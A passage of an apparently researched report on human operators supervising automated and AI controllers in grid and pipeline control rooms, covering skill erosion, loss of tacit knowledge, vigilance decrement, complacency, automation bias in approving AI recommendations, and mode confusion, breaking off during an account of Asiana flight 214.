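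Critics have mostly focused on the lack of a comparison group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal and lists time trends, different patients and the season as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

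A Norwegian trial then failed to find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so only the changes within each row of this table are comparable:

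| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Poland, the last two columns cover the same months because the doctors switched between working with and without AI. In Norway, the AI was no longer in use by the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish doctors may have experienced a temporary effect that disappears once AI is no longer used. This would again point to reliance on the tool rather than lost skill.

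But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss. Given the margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to as low as about 23% or risen to as high as about 31%, and a fall to 23% would be nearly as large as the Polish drop. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group was also still learning over roughly two years, which could have hidden some decay.

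### What a grid or pipeline operator would lose first

None of these researchers tested people who run a grid or a pipeline, so any ranking of those operators' skills is an inference from other jobs. Gan and Gan, who assembled the evidence in September 2026, cited medicine and aviation as the two professions where unaided performance was weaker under routine automation. They concluded that neither case isolates the cause.

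The durability of the pilots' hand-eye skills is little reassurance about these operators, who need no dexterity to select a breaker on a screen and confirm the command. Their remaining manual control is mostly judging amount and timing, such as how much reserve power to order and how early, or how far to slow a pump. These judgements are cognitive and demand accuracy, and both features are associated with faster forgetting.

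Swissgrid's operators would probably first lose their ability to judge the size of a coming imbalance. They used to estimate it themselves before ordering reserves, but the Autopilot now does this for nearly all activations. They might then find it harder to track which reserves are in use and what will run short in an hour. They could preserve some of these skills by assessing the situation themselves before looking at the Autopilot's assessment, but some pilots' thoughts wandered, which suggests that not every operator will do this. Knowledge of how to send the order should last longest, much as the pilots could still tune a radio they never used.

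Operators would keep other skills because the Autopilot does only one job. They still deal with voltages, alarms and overloaded lines themselves, so they practise diagnosing those problems. A controller that also handled overloads would take that practice away. Automation makes less difference to rare tasks, such as restarting a grid after a blackout, because operators have to learn them in drills anyway.

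On a pipeline, automating one task could erode operators' skill at another that nobody had automated. If a learned controller ran the pumps and held the pressures, operators would no longer see, many times a day, how the line responds to their own adjustments. That experience helps them tell a small leak from an ordinary fluctuation. The company might leave leak detection to its operators because they are good at it, and find some years later that they have lost the skill. This is plausible, but none of the studies above tested anything like it.

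A good controller may also give a company less reason to pay for practice. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation whose staff check work alongside an automatic checker. In their illustration, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker is working, and the one with the weakest catches 86.8%. But the first organisation keeps no routine practice, and when its checker fails, its staff initially catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% at the other organisation. These numbers are invented and would change under different assumptions. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because practice costs more than it saves on an average day.

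Swissgrid already compares its operators' forecast errors with the Autopilot's, which is a start toward measuring skill decay. It could ask operators to forecast without seeing the Autopilot's forecast for, say, a few hours every month, and check whether their error grows. The price rule of January 2026 changed how the market reacts to an imbalance, so a larger error might only mean that the task had become harder. To allow for this, Swissgrid would have to compare operators and the Autopilot over the same hours and account for any retraining of the Autopilot. It would also have to report veterans separately from people hired since the Autopilot took over. Otherwise the average error could grow because new staff had never learned to forecast, even if the veterans had lost no skill.

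## Retiring operators and knowledge that was never written down

Swissgrid's operators ordered reserves themselves for decades before the Autopilot took over, but people who join them now will get little chance to. Bainbridge raised this problem in one sentence and offered no evidence for it. She reported "some concern" that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, which nobody could expect later generations to have. If she was right, a company's first years with automation look better than its later ones will, because the first supervisors can still run the process by hand. Their successors can learn only from what the older operators pass on and from the work that automation leaves them.

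### What experienced operators know

Some of what older operators know is tacit, meaning that they use it but have not written it down and may be unable to put it into words. An operator who has worked through several winters may know that a power line on an exposed ridge tends to fail when wet snow comes with a west wind, and move power off it before the storm arrives. On a pipeline, one pressure alarm may sound whenever a neighbouring pump starts. An experienced operator acknowledges it and carries on, while a newcomer spends ten minutes looking for a fault. The experienced operator may also know which nearby technician will pick up the phone if a substation stops reporting at three in the morning.

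In *Being in Control*, Svensson (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in Nordic grid, hydropower and nuclear control rooms and surveyed 15 grid operators. One interviewee, an expert on human factors in nuclear power, feared that more automation would erode operators' "plant knowledge". Svensson also describes field crews as the operators' eyes and ears, and warns that automation may reduce what operators hear from them. Until recently, Nordic grid companies activated manual reserve mainly by telephone, but they have been automating the process. Operators save time when they no longer make these calls, but they may not hear about problems such as a turbine that has been running badly all week.

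### Age and hiring

US figures do not show an unusually old workforce in control rooms. Data USA's *Power plant operators, distributors, & dispatchers*, an unofficial compilation, puts the average age in this occupation at 42.5 in 2024, among about 48,500 workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* gives a median of 42.2 for all employed Americans. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, and the average could be 42.5 even if many workers are close to retirement. Most of these workers run power stations, so the distributors and dispatchers, who control the flow of power on the grid, could be considerably older than the average suggests.

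O*NET's *Browse by Industry*, part of a US government database of occupations, projects job openings between 2024 and 2034. O*NET's *National Employment Trends* gives more detail for power station operators and shows that the openings are counted per year and include jobs left by people who need to be replaced.

| US occupation | Openings a year | Employment by 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant operators | 2,500 | Down 11%, from 31,600 to 28,000 |
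| Power distributors and dispatchers | 800 | Declining |
| Nuclear power reactor operators | 400 | Declining |

A newer Bureau of Labor Statistics projection, which combines the three occupations, shows employment falling by 4% from 2025 to 2035, with about 3,400 openings a year. Because total employment is shrinking, nearly all openings must come from people leaving, but the figures do not separate retirements from changes of occupation. For power plant operators, openings amount to about 8% of jobs a year, so a control room with 20 operators would replace one or two a year. These figures suggest that knowledge is lost steadily rather than in a sudden wave of retirements, and that much depends on what each newcomer learns before more operators leave.

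None of these figures covers pipeline operators, and the Nordic grid companies in Svensson's study keep the number of their control-room operators confidential. Figures for the whole energy industry are a poor substitute. MyChesCo's *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew* reports a government count of 8.4 million US energy jobs, with hiring up in transmission and nuclear power. Control-room and power station operators hold well under 1% of those jobs, so their numbers can fall even when the industry is hiring.

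New operators typically receive extensive on-the-job training, according to the Bureau. One of Svensson's interviewees, from a grid company, said that much of the training there happens during work because operators still make the decisions. The interviewee expected this training to become harder once a computer makes them. An earlier edition of the Bureau's outlook, quoted in the trade magazine POWER, named rerouting power during an outage as a task that suits automation. Newcomers learn how particular lines behave by rerouting power, so automating this task would remove some of their training.

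### How an accounting firm lost a skill

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a team that lost a skill and noticed only when its software was gone. The team worked at AccComp, the paper's name for a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, and tracked how clients' buildings, machines and vehicles lost value over time. Accounting and tax rules treated this loss differently, and accountants had to follow the difference from year to year. There was little official guidance, so they learned mainly by doing the work.

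In 2008 AccComp introduced software that did the calculations and produced the tax reports. It worked so well that the accountants stopped examining the reports, although they were still legally responsible for them. They also rarely used the function that explained the software's calculations. One accountant attended outside training and was supposed to keep the others up to date, but a colleague recalled often not paying attention when this person taught them.

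After seven years, managers withdrew the software because they wanted one standard system across the firm. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets, and the colleague with the outside training soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had allocated the differences between the accounting and tax values. The old software had done this automatically, and some of the accountants had not known that anyone needed to do it.

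An accountant with 15 years at the firm now felt unsure how to do work she had once done by hand. Two others had joined the department at about the time the software arrived and, like the later generations of operators Bainbridge wrote about, had never learned the finer points as thoroughly as she had.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the loss to two processes that reinforced each other. Accountants paid less attention because the software was reliable, so their skills faded and they depended on it more. Meanwhile, the good results gave managers no reason to insist on training or test anyone's knowledge. By the end, one employee and the software vendor held most of the firm's knowledge of the task, and AccComp had to call in the vendor's consultants to trace the errors.

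The accountants rebuilt the skill from old client records, the software's spreadsheets and manual, and the tax law. AccComp held workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and told the accountants to write manuals. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the decision to drop the software.

This evidence comes from one firm, and the researchers relied on 25 interviews without testing anyone's skills before or after. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. He may be right about the benefit, since the firm saved time for seven years. But the software hardly ever made mistakes, so more checking would have found few errors and helped mainly by giving the accountants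 practice.

A grid company could find recovery harder than AccComp did. AccComp had months to correct its figures, and its accountants could partly reconstruct what the software did because it applied written tax rules. A learned controller has no such rules to recover. AccComp's consultants also knew the tax law, which applies to every firm in the country, while a controller's vendor may know nothing about a particular line on a ridge. But grid operators would still handle related tasks themselves, as Swissgrid's do, and outside pressure may stop a company from neglecting its skills. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention hospitals as facing such pressure.

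### Interviews, shadowing and recorded decisions

Companies can try to collect tacit knowledge from operators before they leave. In the late 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed a structured interview for this purpose, the critical decision method. The interviewer asks for one difficult incident in which the person's experience made a difference. An operator who cannot explain in general how to recognise a dangerous storm may still remember what looked wrong during a particular one. The interviewer then goes back over the story to build a timeline and mark each decision, and asks what the person noticed at that point, what they expected to happen, and which other options they considered. The interview ends with hypothetical questions, such as what a novice would have missed.

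Memories change, and people who know how an incident ended tend to describe their decisions as more deliberate than they were. They may also give a sensible reason that played no part in the decision. Interviews about incidents focus on dramatic events, so an operator might never mention a false pressure alarm that they stopped noticing years ago.

Shadowing is better at finding such habits. A newcomer sits beside an experienced operator, sees the alarm go unanswered and asks why. The newcomer also hears the operator's phone calls and learns whom to call. However, a month of shadowing in summer will not show how a line behaves in snow, and an operator who supervises a good controller may do little worth watching. The newcomer also cannot easily see when an operator considers an action and decides against it. Asking operators to think aloud can reveal this, but may distract them when they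 are busy.

A company can also ask operators to record their decisions as they make them, with the reason, the expected result and any option they rejected. This keeps hindsight from distorting the record. But the notes will probably be shortest in an emergency, when they would be most useful, and operators may write cautiously if they expect an investigator to read them.

Some operators may not want to share everything they know. Bainbridge wrote that skill is a major part of a worker's status, and an operator who fears being replaced has little reason to help document the job. Even a full set of notes doesn't give newcomers practice in solving problems. AccComp's workshops did, because the accountants had to solve the example cases themselves. A grid company could do the same with old incidents, hiding the outcome until the newcomer has decided what to do.

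### Can AI preserve the knowledge?

Control rooms already record a great deal, so a company might hope to keep its operators' knowledge after they retire by training AI on their logs. How well this works would depend on the kind of knowledge. It would probably work well for the false pressure alarm, because a program can go through years of records and find that the alarm nearly always follows a pump start and clears without any action. It could also find similar patterns that no operator would think to mention.

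The line on the ridge is a harder case. The log shows that someone moved power off it at 4 p.m., but probably not that the operator was worried about snow. A program that also has weather records might find the connection, but it might equally attribute the action to the time of day or to maintenance nearby. If dangerous snow comes once every five years, ten years of logs contain two examples, perhaps from operators who handled them differently. The log alone also doesn't show whether moving the power prevented a failure or made no difference.

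Logs are especially poor at showing why an operator did nothing. An alarm acknowledged without further action looks the same whether the operator correctly judged it false or missed a real fault. Recorded phone calls and written reasons would help, and a language model could make them easier to search. But the company has to collect them while people still make the decisions, because once an automated controller takes over, new logs mostly record what it did.

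A good archive could also discourage people from learning. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that AccComp's accountants lost the motivation to keep up their knowledge because it seemed to be available in the software. Operators could come to rely on an AI archive in the same way. A newcomer could look up the advice about wet snow, but without experience, they would struggle to tell whether it still applied after engineers rebuilt part of the line.

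### What newcomers bring

Companies do not need to preserve everything their older operators know. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that maintaining an obsolete skill takes time away from learning a useful one. Knowing which power station to telephone for reserve matters less once a system activates the reserve automatically. Experience can also mislead. An operator who has dismissed an alarm as false for 15 years may dismiss it when it is real, while a newcomer would investigate.

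Newcomers may also suit some of the new work better. Svensson's interviewees expected operators to need more IT skills, and one from a grid company said that decisions would increasingly be about an algorithm's input data, made well before the hour in which the power flows. Interviewees from nuclear power thought junior operators might prefer digital systems and find them more intuitive, but this impression of what juniors like is weak evidence that they would handle a fault better. The interviewees disagreed about whether operators in a highly automated control room would still need the same technical knowledge as today.

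Today's newcomers may even get more practice than their predecessors did. Wind and solar power have made the Nordic grid less predictable, and an interviewee from hydropower said the work had shifted from monitoring towards action over the past ten to twenty years. Operators who joined during that period have had many chances to learn how the grid behaves when supply changes quickly. Older operators learned much of their trade on a steadier grid, so some of the knowledge most worth recording may belong to colleagues who are far from retirement.

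## Falling attention and over-reliance in quiet control rooms

Wind and solar power have given some grid operators more to do, but an automatic controller like Swissgrid's takes routine work away. Its operators spend more of the shift waiting for something to go wrong, and they can miss it for three reasons that are easy to confuse. The vigilance decrement means that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch. Complacency means checking an automatic system less often than its real failure rate warrants. Automation bias means following the system's advice, or assuming all is well when it gives no alert, despite other evidence to the contrary.

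Suppose a pipeline starts to leak while a learned controller is holding the pressure. An operator who has watched the pressure trace for an hour and misses a small drop shows a vigilance decrement. One who hasn't opened the pressure display all shift, because the controller has always worked, may be complacent. One who sees that less oil is reaching the end of the pipeline than entering it, but blames a faulty meter because the leak-detection software hasn't raised an alarm, shows automation bias.

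Researchers don't always distinguish complacency from automation bias in the same way. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a long run of correct automation. They associate wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. But an operator who misses a fault when no warning sounds may have ignored the gauges, or may have read them and trusted the lack of a warning instead. The company needs to know which happened to prevent a repeat.

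### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a clock with a blank face and a single hand, which moved one step every second. Twelve times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the hand jumped two steps instead. Observers sat alone with the clock for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump.

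In the results Mackworth published in 1948, observers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later one, so most of the decline came early. Their performance did not decline when they alternated half an hour at the clock with half an hour off. A telephone call during the session asking them to do even better also brought detection back up for a while, so they evidently could still see the jumps when they tried.

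Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on watching a quiet display from this work. Detection fell less than that limit suggests, since observers still caught over 70% of the jumps at the end of two hours. But missing one signal in four is serious when the signal could mean a submarine or a leak.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A detection rate can fall because observers notice signals less well or because they have become less willing to report what they notice. Researchers can tell the two apart with signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, by also counting false alarms, the reports made when there was no signal.

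The theory treats each look at the display as producing some amount of evidence. Random variation means that a normal reading sometimes looks suspicious and a real fault sometimes looks normal. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from a fault and the average evidence from normal running, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, describes how much evidence the observer demands before reporting. If both kinds of evidence follow a normal distribution with the same spread, then:

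d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. An invented example shows an observer early and late in a watch:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90% | 75% |
| False alarms | 5% | 3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.18 | 0.60 |

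This observer has become less able to tell a fault from normal running and more reluctant to report one. If only the reluctance had changed, hits would have fallen from 90% to about 85% as false alarms fell from 5% to 3%. Hits fell another ten percentage points because the observer's sensitivity also dropped.

Operators can have good reason to hesitate before reporting a suspicious reading, because faults are so rare that most such readings are false alarms, and each report may send a crew out at night. In the 1960s, Peter Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley found that observers who had practised with frequent signals showed a larger decline in detection when signals became rare. Some of the decline in laboratory studies may therefore come from people adjusting their expectations.

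A loss of sensitivity is harder to defend. Parasuraman reported in 1979 that it occurs mainly when events come quickly and observers have to compare each one with something they remember. Most control-room readings change slowly, but an operator who has to judge whether a voltage is lower than it was an hour ago still relies on memory. A graph of the last few hours removes the need to remember earlier readings.

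### Missing what the automation missed

Mackworth's observers had one task and no machine to help them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people several tasks in a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

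For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions through all four 30-minute sessions, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant rate detected roughly a third of the malfunctions the routine missed, compared with roughly four-fifths for those whose rate kept changing.

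Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Simple boredom is therefore an unlikely explanation, because people with less to do performed better. A good record also does not seem to be the whole cause, since some people in the constant group had automation that missed nearly half of the malfunctions. Perhaps automation that performs consistently, whether well or badly, lets people settle into a fixed way of dividing their attention.

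Malfunctions also came every minute or so in this experiment. A control-room operator may wait months for an automatic controller to fail, so the percentages don't apply to control rooms.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this and later experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias led both individuals and teams to miss problems and to act wrongly on bad advice. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute much of both problems to how people allocate attention. Each time an operator skips a check and nothing bad happens, the next check seems less necessary.

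Quiet and busy shifts therefore carry different risks. The vigilance decrement occurs when operators watch a display on which little happens. Complacency is more likely when a storm has taken out two lines, the phones are ringing, and the automatic controller appears to be the only thing that doesn't need attention.

### How often should an operator check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that experiments like these do not show complacency. An operator has limited attention, so it can be best to check a reliable system only rarely, and even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures. *Complacency*, a page by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals.

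A simple model shows how rarely the best strategy may require a check. Say that each check costs an amount of attention a, that the controller fails λ times an hour, and that an undetected failure does harm d an hour. If the operator checks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, and the total cost per hour is:

a/T + λdT/2

The combined loss from checking and undetected failures is lowest when the interval between checks is T = √(2a/λd), where a is the attention each check takes, λ is the failure rate, and d is the attention the company would give up to avoid an hour of undetected failure. Suppose a check takes one minute and the company would give up 500 minutes of attention to avoid that hour. If the controller fails once every ten hours, the operator should check it every 12 minutes. If it fails once every 1,000 hours, the best interval is two hours. A failure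 that begins just after a check would then continue for nearly two hours, even though the operator followed the schedule correctly.

The result depends on knowing how often the controller fails. The company may have a good estimate of a learned controller's failure rate on ordinary days but none for conditions that were rare in the training data. When Switzerland changed its price rule in January 2026, Swissgrid's operators had reason to check the Autopilot more often, however well it had performed in 2025. A fixed checking interval would be too long then and probably too short on a calm Sunday.

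Moray and Inagaki's argument does not fit the 1993 experiment well, because the automation failed so often that frequent checks were worthwhile. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate the best monitoring strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task and compare it with earlier data. According to this model, people should monitor the same way regardless of how reliable the automation is. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model recommends, which is consistent with complacency. But their efficiency rose over time, when growing complacency should have lowered it.

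### A label or an explanation

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) make a more basic objection in *Human factors and folk models*. They argue that complacency is a popular notion presented as science. In their view, the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, cannot be proved wrong, and is stretched to situations it was never meant to cover. They want researchers to describe what operators do instead of inferring their states of mind.

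Blaming complacency in an accident report can be circular. An investigator learns that an operator missed a warning, concludes that the operator was complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason for the missed warning. This doesn't help the company decide whether to change the display, the workload or the training.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 to Dekker and Hollnagel's paper and to an earlier one by Dekker and David Woods. They defended the related concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, which they said researchers can measure through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports. These measures are separate from performance, so a prediction that links the two can turn out false. Their reply is convincing for trust, because an experimenter can ask people how far they trust a system before it fails. It is weaker on complacency,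 which was Dekker and Hollnagel's main example but is not one of the three concepts.

Experiments that measure checking directly give better evidence of complacency. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, gave 24 people a simulated process plant and an automatic aid that diagnosed its faults. Verifying a diagnosis required looking at certain information, and the researchers recorded how much of it the participants viewed. They recorded this before anyone knew whether a participant would follow a wrong diagnosis, so the measure was independent of the error it was meant to explain. The participants checked too little, and those who followed wrong advice had checked especially little. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more.

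This answers the charge of circularity when someone can list what a careful operator would check. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* partly answers the complaint that the concept of complacency lacks a mechanism. It describes a computer simulation of learning that reproduces several known results, including the effect of varying reliability and the benefit of periodically returning control to operators. However, a simulation built after the experiments can be adjusted to fit them, so matching their results is weaker support than predicting a new one would be.

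Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism of "complacency" still holds for accident reports, because investigators rarely know how often the operator normally checked the system or how often it needed checking. "The operator opened the pressure display once in six hours" is more useful than "the operator was complacent", and a company can usually get that information from its logs.

### Control rooms by day and night

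Mackworth's observers couldn't talk, write or leave the clock. Control-room operators take phone calls, fill in logs, plan the next switching job and talk about football. They also watch for events that have causes and consequences, such as a pressure drop, unlike the double jumps of Mackworth's clock hand. Operators can often predict a pressure drop from what they know about the plant.

*There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant Than Meets the Eye* (Mumaw, Roth and colleagues, 2000) describes observations of operators at work in nuclear control rooms. Besides scanning displays for signals, the operators worked out which readings mattered that day and set up reminders for themselves, such as leaving a chart recorder's door open to mark it as one to watch, or changing an alarm's limit so that it would sound at a useful moment. *An Absence of Vigilance Decrement in a Complex Dynamic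 Task* (Moray and Haudegond, 1998) reported no decline in monitoring performance over time. However, researchers have repeatedly found the vigilance decrement in simulations of semi-automated train driving, computer intrusion detection and industrial process control, so a realistic task alone does not prevent it.

These habits offer some protection, but they depend on operators having something to do and knowing the process. An AI controller that takes over the planning and the phone calls could make the operators' job more like watching Mackworth's clock. Nobody appears to have measured this in a working control room.

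Good field measurements of the vigilance decrement are scarce because nobody keeps a list of the signals that operators missed. Records of other errors fill part of the gap. In 1955 Bjerner, Holm and Swensson analysed some 20 years of ledgers in which shift workers at a Swedish gasworks had written down meter readings. Errors peaked in the early hours of the morning, with a smaller peak in the afternoon. This pattern depends on the time of day, whereas the vigilance decrement depends on how long a person has been watching. Limits on working hours can reduce fatigue without making a two-hour watch any easier.

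Some operators sleep on night shifts. Torsvall, Åkerstedt and colleagues (1989) recorded the brain activity of 25 shift workers at a paper mill and found that about a fifth of them fell asleep during the night shift. In March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania to shut down after its inspectors learned that control-room staff had been sleeping or otherwise inattentive on duty for at least five months, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Colleagues and supervisors had come to accept this, probably because the plant kept running.

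By contrast, reviews of air traffic controllers' errors in the United States have found many in the first half-hour after a controller takes over a position, before much of a vigilance decrement can develop. An incomplete picture of the traffic seems a likelier cause. These counts can mislead, though, because controllers change positions often, which leaves fewer of them at the desk to make errors late in a long stint.

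### Approving what the AI recommends

The protection that an advisory tool's approval step gives against inattention and bad advice depends on whether the operator checks each recommendation before approving it. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and operators approve 99% of them. Even if all ten rejections are correct, operators still approve ten wrong recommendations. Yet the approval rate looks reasonable for a tool that is right 98% of the time.

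Checking also finds few errors for the time it takes. An operator who spent two minutes checking each of 40 recommendations in a shift would take 80 minutes and, on average, encounter less than one wrong recommendation. Operators who approve at a glance will usually be right, and the habit grows for the same reason Parasuraman and Manzey gave for skipped checks.

Radiology offers some of the clearest recent evidence that experience only partly protects against over-reliance. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

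| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The very experienced group resisted bad advice better but still made errors more than half the time. A grid operator about to switch off a line might take more care than a radiologist reading prepared images for a study, where no patient's health is at risk, but the operator may also have much less time.

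*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments covering many tasks. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. If this holds in control rooms, requiring a person to approve each of the Autopilot's forecasts would probably make them worse on average. A company might still want that person there, because average accuracy is a poor measure of how often someone stops a rare and dangerous action.

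Few such studies have tested grid operators. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which an operator uses a neural network that recommends how to prevent an overload if a piece of equipment fails. The researchers record how long the operator takes, how much the operator changes on the grid, and how far the equipment remains outside its limits. They also monitor the operator's heartbeat, which varies less under mental strain, and ask how reliable the tool seems. Only one person took part in the pilot, so it can't show how often operators approve bad advice.

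Wenskovitch and colleagues also point out that an overload can have several acceptable remedies. This makes unchecked approval hard to detect, because a plan that an operator approved at a glance may be adequate even if a better one was available. To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to include some clearly wrong recommendations and see whether operators reject them.

Operators can also rely too little on automation and lose the benefit of good advice. Swissgrid's operators, for example, hardly used their advisory tool. Training operators to be suspicious may reduce wrong approvals but increase wrong rejections. In signal-detection terms, this shifts their criterion without improving their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. To improve sensitivity, a company would have to give operators better evidence, such as a contingency analysis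 of the recommended action, shown beside the recommendation.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that oversight can create an illusion of control when the people responsible for an AI system have no real means of preventing harm. They recommend several layers of oversight, including one in which people who are not approving the system's actions in real time review its performance over days or weeks. A grid company could run a sample of the recommendations its operators approved last month through its grid simulator and count the unsafe ones.

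## Mode confusion and automation surprises

An operator can watch an automatic system closely and still be wrong about what it will do next. Many systems have several modes, settings that change how the system responds to the same command or reading. In mode confusion, the operator is mistaken about which mode the system is in, and so about what it will do. For example, a pump controller on a pipeline may hold the pressure steady in one mode and the pump's speed in another. If a valve downstream partly closes and the pressure rises, the controller slows the pump in the first mode and does nothing in the second. An operator who thinks the controller is holding the pressure when it is holding the speed will wrongly expect it to slow the pump.

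An automation surprise occurs when an automatic system does something its operator did not expect, or does nothing when the operator expected it to act. Mode confusion is one cause. Surprises can also occur when an operator knows the mode but not what the system does in that mode under unusual conditions. The human-factors researcher Earl Wiener summed up pilots' difficulties in three questions, which Sarter and Woods (1993) quote in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

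### Pilots and the flight management system

Nadine Sarter and David Woods ran three studies of airline pilots and the flight management system, which can fly an aircraft along a programmed route. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the pilots' descriptions are more useful than the percentages.

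In 28 reports, the system had changed mode without a command. Typically, a pilot had chosen a rate of climb or descent that took the airspeed out of its permitted range. The system then switched to a mode that protected the speed, and the rate could change dramatically. In another report, the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started descending. The pilots had levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 and had never corrected the cruise altitude in the computer. By the time they started the descent, the speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots, and the computer then took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its planned path. The automation surprised these pilots even though they had engaged the mode they wanted, so this was not a case of mode confusion.

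Sarter and Woods also observed ten crews who were learning to fly the aircraft. The crews soon mastered standard tasks, but even in their last sessions many had trouble working out how the parts of the system interacted.

In the third study, 20 pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training. Before take-off, an experimenter asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, pushes the thrust levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out this step, and only three of the other four could explain why it was necessary.

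Later in the flight, Sarter and Woods cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The signal's indications vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing an indication is a poor way to show that something has gone wrong.

These failure rates do not carry over to ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods designed the scenario to expose weaknesses they had already found. In many answers, pilots also only described what they would do, and they might act differently when the levers actually moved. Experience helped with some problems. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once without activating the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But experience did not reliably show pilots the gaps in their knowledge. They could get by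 for years with a few familiar modes, and one comment after the flight was "I never knew that I did not know this."

In 1997, Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings brought together this and other research in a handbook chapter called "Automation Surprises". They described the surprises as failures of coordination between people and machines, which begin when an operator is wrong about what the system is set to do. The problem is worst when a system changes its behaviour without a new instruction and gives little indication of the change, because an operator who hasn't just pressed a button has less reason to look at the screen.

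### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

Asiana Flight 214 was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected flight level change speed (FLCH SPD), a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that this altitude was 3,000 feet. The aircraft was already below it, so the automatic system began a climb.

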